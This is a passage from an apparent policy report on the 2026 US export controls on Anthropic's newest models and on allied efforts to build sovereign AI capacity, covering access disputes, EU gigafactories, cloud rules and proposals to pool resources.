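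Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved Fable 5's release. The two sides had already clashed earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to get rid of Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models, which would be strange if it feared what allies could do with such models in general.

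The quarrel cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI faced pressure as well. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Officials were probably worried about both companies' models, and bad relations with Anthropic probably led them to issue an order rather than a request. Either way, the dispute was mainly between Washington and an American company, and it hurt the allies although they were not its target.

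### Why American organizations came back first

The June 26 letter is better evidence of home preference than the original order, because the letter gave American organizations an easier route to Mythos 5 than allied ones, though only for a few days. Anthropic described the American organizations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a passage from the letter that exempts foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic. Washington had switched from restricting access by nationality to restricting it by employer, so a Korean engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank in New York but not at Samsung in Seoul.

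There is an administrative case for starting with American employers, since Washington can police them more easily than foreign companies like Samsung. Officials under pressure to end an embarrassing shutdown would naturally start with organizations they knew. They also withheld Fable 5 from both Americans and foreigners until they were ready to release it to both.

But Washington already had something to build on with the allies. Anthropic had set security requirements for its foreign Glasswing partners and had worked with the government on the expansion that brought them in. American officials already knew NATO and South Korea's internet security agency. If the department wanted only trustworthy users with important systems to protect, it could have put some of these partners on the list. Washington probably put American infrastructure first, as most governments would put their own, and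 that is a preference even if nobody meant to weaken Korea or Europe.

A four-day lead with one model would do little to help a government stay ahead of its allies. The treatment of Mythos 5 after June 30 is harder to dismiss as evidence of that aim. The legal barrier was gone, yet Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access within Glasswing, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The German Marshall Fund describes the organizations that got the model back as approved American government bodies and Glasswing participants, but doesn't say whether any were foreign. A long delay for allied partners that met the same security requirements as American ones would point to home preference. If the delay continued despite repeated offers of inspections, it would begin to look like concern about relative gains.

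### Access without a guarantee

In the June settlement, Anthropic made commitments to the American government, which alone could decide whether the company had kept them. Allies received no commitments of their own. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had already created a voluntary process in which developers can give officials up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to trusted partners. OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-5.6 a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable procedure. Allied governments might therefore have to wait while American officials examined a model, even when nobody objected to allies having it.

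In July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that aims to set up regular channels for Europeans to get secure access to advanced models. The EU and the United States had also agreed in their trade framework to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity, under which each would accept the other's security checks. A company that had passed a European check might then qualify for an American model without a second check. This would reduce leakage and make it harder to justify serving Americans first, but Washington could still stop access.

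At Evian, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition that would set binding safety rules, organize access to advanced models and keep chips from adversaries. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group as a start. It argues that Washington needs partners such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea because they control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and export controls will not work without them.

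That dependence gives the allies something to trade. The Netherlands could, for example, offer tighter controls on ASML's service contracts in China in return for a promise that Dutch banks and agencies would get new models at the same time as American ones. This would be ordinary bargaining over shares, and both sides could gain from it. But the Dutch would give up sales immediately in exchange for a promise about models that do not exist yet. After June, they would have reason to worry that a future commerce secretary could send another letter.

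On September 29, 2026, leading American AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Audits could make officials more comfortable with foreign access to the models, but meeting these deadlines would not entitle any ally to it.

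Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

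If developers kept their strongest models for internal use, allied companies would be in the same position as most American ones, since neither a bank in Frankfurt nor one in Chicago could buy access. Allied countries would still fall behind the United States. If a developer used a secret model to design better chips or medicines, the first profits, jobs and tax revenue would mostly go to the United States, where the leading developers are. An ally could not change this by accepting inspections or promising to keep the Chinese out, because no American official would have denied it access.

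## Allied attempts to build without American control, 2025 to 2026

America's allies had started building their own AI capacity well before June 2026, when Washington's order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly the United States could cut them off. They call the goal sovereign AI, meaning chips, data centers or models that a state can keep using without another state's permission. None of their large computing programs fully meets that goal yet, because nearly all rely on American chips.

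### Europe's gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centers that would rent computing power to European companies, researchers and governments. The plan would use up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion in private money, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The capacities below are the minimums in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary presentation by the EU's supercomputing body.

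| | Each of four medium sites | Each of three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Host countries are supposed to match the EU's contribution to AI gigafactories. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The rest depends on the next EU budget, which member states have not yet agreed on.

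Estimates from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI imply that the five American companies with the most AI computing power owned about 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an average of 2.4 million each. All seven gigafactories at full size would together have a quarter of that average, and the first would probably not open until 2028. The full €30 billion is about what the biggest American technology companies spend on computing clusters in three weeks of 2026.

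The program is also late. An early, informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. But three weeks before the November deadline nobody had submitted a bid, and Brussels moved the deadline to December 3, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders rarely submit early. A second delay looks worse. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the medium sites until February 4, 2027, because some governments had not finished budgeting for their share.

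### National programs

AI funding in France is mostly private, and much of it is foreign. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of investment, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE. Japan's SoftBank has since promised up to €75 billion for 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Chandler in *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*. Those 5 gigawatts would be several times the combined capacity of the seven gigafactories.

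Germany has smaller projects. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia opened a €1 billion data center in Munich in early 2026 with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the German software company SAP agreed to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through its own cloud, which uses Microsoft technology.

Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in July 2025 and plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. It has also set aside up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Canada committed C$2 billion to AI computing in 2024. Up to C$240 million of this went to the Toronto developer Cohere to use a new Canadian data center run by the American company CoreWeave.

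Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. One of the main recipients is Rapidus, which wants to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027 with technology from IBM. Rapidus would reduce Japan's dependence on Taiwan but not its dependence on the United States.

South Korea is trying hardest to build its own models. Its government ran a contest among domestic developers and in January 2026 eliminated the internet company Naver, whose entry used a component from China's Alibaba. But Korea turned to Nvidia for computing power. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips, up to 50,000 of them for the government.

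### What would survive a cut-off

Washington could bar foreigners from American models, order American cloud companies to stop serving a country, or block chip exports to it. The table shows the likely effect of each measure on four programs.

| Program | No American models | No American cloud companies | No new American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Keep running | Keep running if Europeans operate them | Keep running but cannot expand |
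| Cohere in Canada | Keeps its models | Loses CoreWeave's data center | Cannot expand |
| SAP's service for German agencies | Loses OpenAI's models | Loses Microsoft's support | Cannot expand |
| South Korea's national models | Keep running | Keep running on Korean-owned chips | Keep running but fall behind |

A chip embargo would work slowly. EuroHPC JU treats five years as the normal life of this equipment, so a gigafactory would lose its value gradually. Its owners would also need software updates from the chipmaker, and Washington could try to block them.

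The EU has not yet tried to end its dependence on American chips. After the EU's trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. Stan (2026) objects in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips remain American. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to consider European chips, mainly in the second phase. Bidders may also sign up American cloud companies as large customers, and those companies would keep control of the capacity they rent.

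In June 2026 the Commission proposed a second Chips Act, which would support a European factory for the most advanced AI chips. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, expects only a modest effect, because Europe's share of chip manufacturing has stayed at 8 to 10 percent since the 1990s. The factory would also need American machines, so the foreign direct product rule could still apply to its chips.

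### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

On June 28, 2026, two days before Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's newest models, the Austrian government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalization, to Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission. Pröll suggested exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", as quoted in Aaj News' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). According to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, his reason was that the whole EU market had lost access overnight.

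Pröll conceded that people would doubt it could be done, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). In March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the German Social Democrat Matthias Mieves had already urged Chancellor Merz and the Commission's president to invite the company, DW reported.

The doubts are justified. A European office would not have helped in June, because the order covered foreigners everywhere. Washington would have to let copies of the models leave the United States before European data centers could run them, and even then an American parent company would have to obey American orders. To escape those orders, Anthropic would have to move its headquarters, its developers and its computing power. In October 2025 the company agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, far more than the EU's public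 data centers have.

Pröll wanted Europe to share in an American company's work, not to hold it back. The letter is therefore good evidence of dependence risk but very weak evidence of resentment at American gains.

### Who hosts and who pays

Eighteen EU members signed the agreement to jointly buy computing time from the gigafactories. Austria and the Netherlands did not. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, each government pays only toward a site on its own territory and does not help choose the winners. The EU and the host together cover up to a third of the cost of the computing equipment. A host that pays a sixth of that cost can therefore attract the rest from the EU budget and private investors.

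EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) projects sites in at least seven countries, so as many as eleven of the eighteen countries may get none. Lithuania, for example, might help pay for a German site through the EU budget and host nothing. It would have had reason to stay out if it strongly minded Germany's gain, but the German site would go ahead anyway and Lithuania would only give up its own chance of hosting one, which is why Snidal expects states to join. Countries without a site can also buy computing time from those that have one.

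One site with 600,000 H100-equivalents could train a much larger model than any of the seven sites, each in a different country, could alone. Governments might prefer seven smaller sites because they fear falling behind their neighbors, or simply because each wants a share of the investment. A single site would also be hard to supply with electricity.

France's Mistral has received some support from other European countries. The Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025. Two months later, France and Germany announced plans for Mistral and SAP to supply AI to both countries' public administrations. If the German government had mainly resented French progress, it would have kept that work for German companies. But SAP is also selling OpenAI's models, so Germany is not relying entirely on a European AI developer.

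### Who counts as European

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of protection for the cloud services that governments buy. The table summarizes these levels as described by Blancato and in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

| Level | Main requirement | American providers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | Qualify |
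| 2 | Staff in the EU and safeguards against foreign access and sanctions | Could qualify through partnerships with EU companies |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Excluded unless the Commission exempts their country |
| 4 | EU control of the provider and its software, with no exemptions | Excluded |

British, Japanese and Korean providers would face the same rules. They could earn an exemption at level 3 only if their country has an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, keeps its market open to EU cloud companies, and has no power to make providers degrade or disrupt their services. All three countries have the data-protection decision. The last condition would be hard for the United States to meet after the June order. Britain might also struggle to meet it, since its demand for access to encrypted data led Apple to withdraw a security feature from British users in 2025.

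Governments would also have to slightly favor bidders that contribute to Europe's technology industry. The proposal suggests awarding at most 15 of 120 points for this. A European company that received all 15 would beat a Korean company that received none if it trailed by 10 points on everything else, but would lose if it trailed by 16.

The second Chips Act is more generous to partners. Chandler reports that it would treat companies from countries with a semiconductor partnership as domestic, and that Japan signed one in May 2026. The gigafactories are even more open, because companies from any OECD country, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Korea and the United States, may join a bid as long as an EU-controlled company leads it. Germany's KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, had asked for stricter terms excluding any consortium dominated by a large foreign cloud company.

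Within the EU, France wants a European preference while Germany wants to include more outsiders, according to Blancato. French cloud companies and Mistral would gain from a preference, and German exporters have more to lose from American retaliation. These domestic interests explain the split well enough without assuming that Germany fears France.

### Proposals to pool resources

No ally could easily pay for a frontier program alone if costs keep rising. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. The seven gigafactories together would provide a few percent of that computing capacity.

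Belfield proposed a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow in stages, absorb competing projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Governments and companies would share the cost, the United States would lead, and training would take place at a few heavily guarded sites. In return, allies would get access to advanced chips and a share of the benefits.

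That offer is less attractive now, because most treaty allies can already buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them, but they lack protection against being cut off. An American-led project would provide that protection only if the allies could keep using the results over Washington's objection, for example by holding copies of the models in their own territory. Washington would then give up part of its lead to states that contribute far less computing power, and Tucker's model predicts that it would demand a lot in return.

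Some proposals would pool resources without the United States. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. CERN charges its members roughly in proportion to their national income and gives each one vote. An AI laboratory could divide costs and control the same way.

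The benefits would be harder to divide. CERN publishes its discoveries, and a French physicist loses nothing when a German reads them. An advanced model has commercial and military uses, so members would have to decide whose companies could sell it and whose armies could use it. If they published it instead, China could use it too.

### Cost, delay, free-riding and retaliation

A study for CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that the proposed cloud law would cost €115 billion over ten years, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026). The companies paying for the study would lose sales under the law, so the estimate is probably too high. Even so, it averages €11.5 billion a year, about 4 percent of the €264 billion the EU spends annually on American IT products and services, by the Commission's count.

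ITIF's *The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) argues that Europe's real problem is slow productivity growth and that protection would make it worse by delaying adoption of new technology. This objection is strong where European services are much worse than American ones. Electricity in the EU can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

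Meanwhile, Europe's dependence on American cloud providers has been growing. European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. The EU's cloud law was still a proposal in November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Akin Gump expects lawmakers to adopt it in 2027 (*EU Tech Package Unveiled*).

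The gigafactories allow free-riding, because users in any EuroHPC member country may rent them. Dutch and Austrian companies could benefit even though their governments have promised no national money. This may be tolerable, since paying customers also help keep the sites in business. Free-riding would be a bigger problem for a jointly funded model, because every ally would like to have it as a backup but would prefer that the others pay for it.

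The Commission left an explicit "Buy European" rule out of the cloud law to avoid American retaliation, according to Blancato. When Washington criticized the package before its release, a Commission spokesman replied, "It's not about the United States, it's about Europe" (Agence Europe's *European Commission warns Trump administration that future legislative package on tech sovereignty*, 2026). The American ambassador, Andrew Puzder, still worried that Europe was trying to "decouple" (Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China*, 2026). The threat of retaliation is credible, since President Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs that same month on EU countries planning new digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

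### Insurance or catching up

Suppose a European cloud service would cost a hospital system €10 million a year more than an American one, and suddenly losing the American service would cost it €400 million. The European service is worth the extra money if the chance of a cut-off is above 2.5 percent a year. The June order gave every ally reason to raise its estimate of that chance. A government that does not care how much Americans earn would make this calculation, whereas one that wanted to narrow the gap with the United States might pay the extra €10 million even if it saw no risk.

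Most of the European package looks like insurance against suppliers cutting off service. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes the cloud law's aim as ensuring that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public services. The law's strictest level would cover only about 1 percent of public-sector data. The law would also speed up permits for data centers, and Blancato warns that American companies may benefit most because they have the most money to build them. A law that makes it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to expand in Europe is probably not meant mainly to close the gap with the United States.

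But the EU wants more than insurance. The European Commission's *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026) says the package will help Europe become a leader in AI, and Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* adds that Brussels hopes for leverage in some markets. These aims do not show a relative-gains motive, because a bigger AI industry would bring jobs and tax revenue whether or not it narrowed the gap with the United States. A better test would be whether the EU kept paying extra for European services after a binding American promise never to cut Europe off, since insurance would no longer explain the extra spending.

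So far these efforts have not replaced cooperation with the United States. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative at about the time the Commission published its package, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) argues that Europe cannot reduce its reliance in the short or medium term without working with American providers.

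A modest alternative could make it safer for allies to rely on American AI services. Suppose American AI is worth 10 units a year to Germany, which would be left with 2 if Washington cut it off. By threatening to do so, Washington could demand concessions worth up to 8. If Germany had a European alternative worth 6, Washington could demand only up to 4. Germany would still prefer the American service and would have less to fear from using it. But the alternative would run on American chips, so if Washington stopped selling those too, the alternative's value would fall back toward 2 over about five years.
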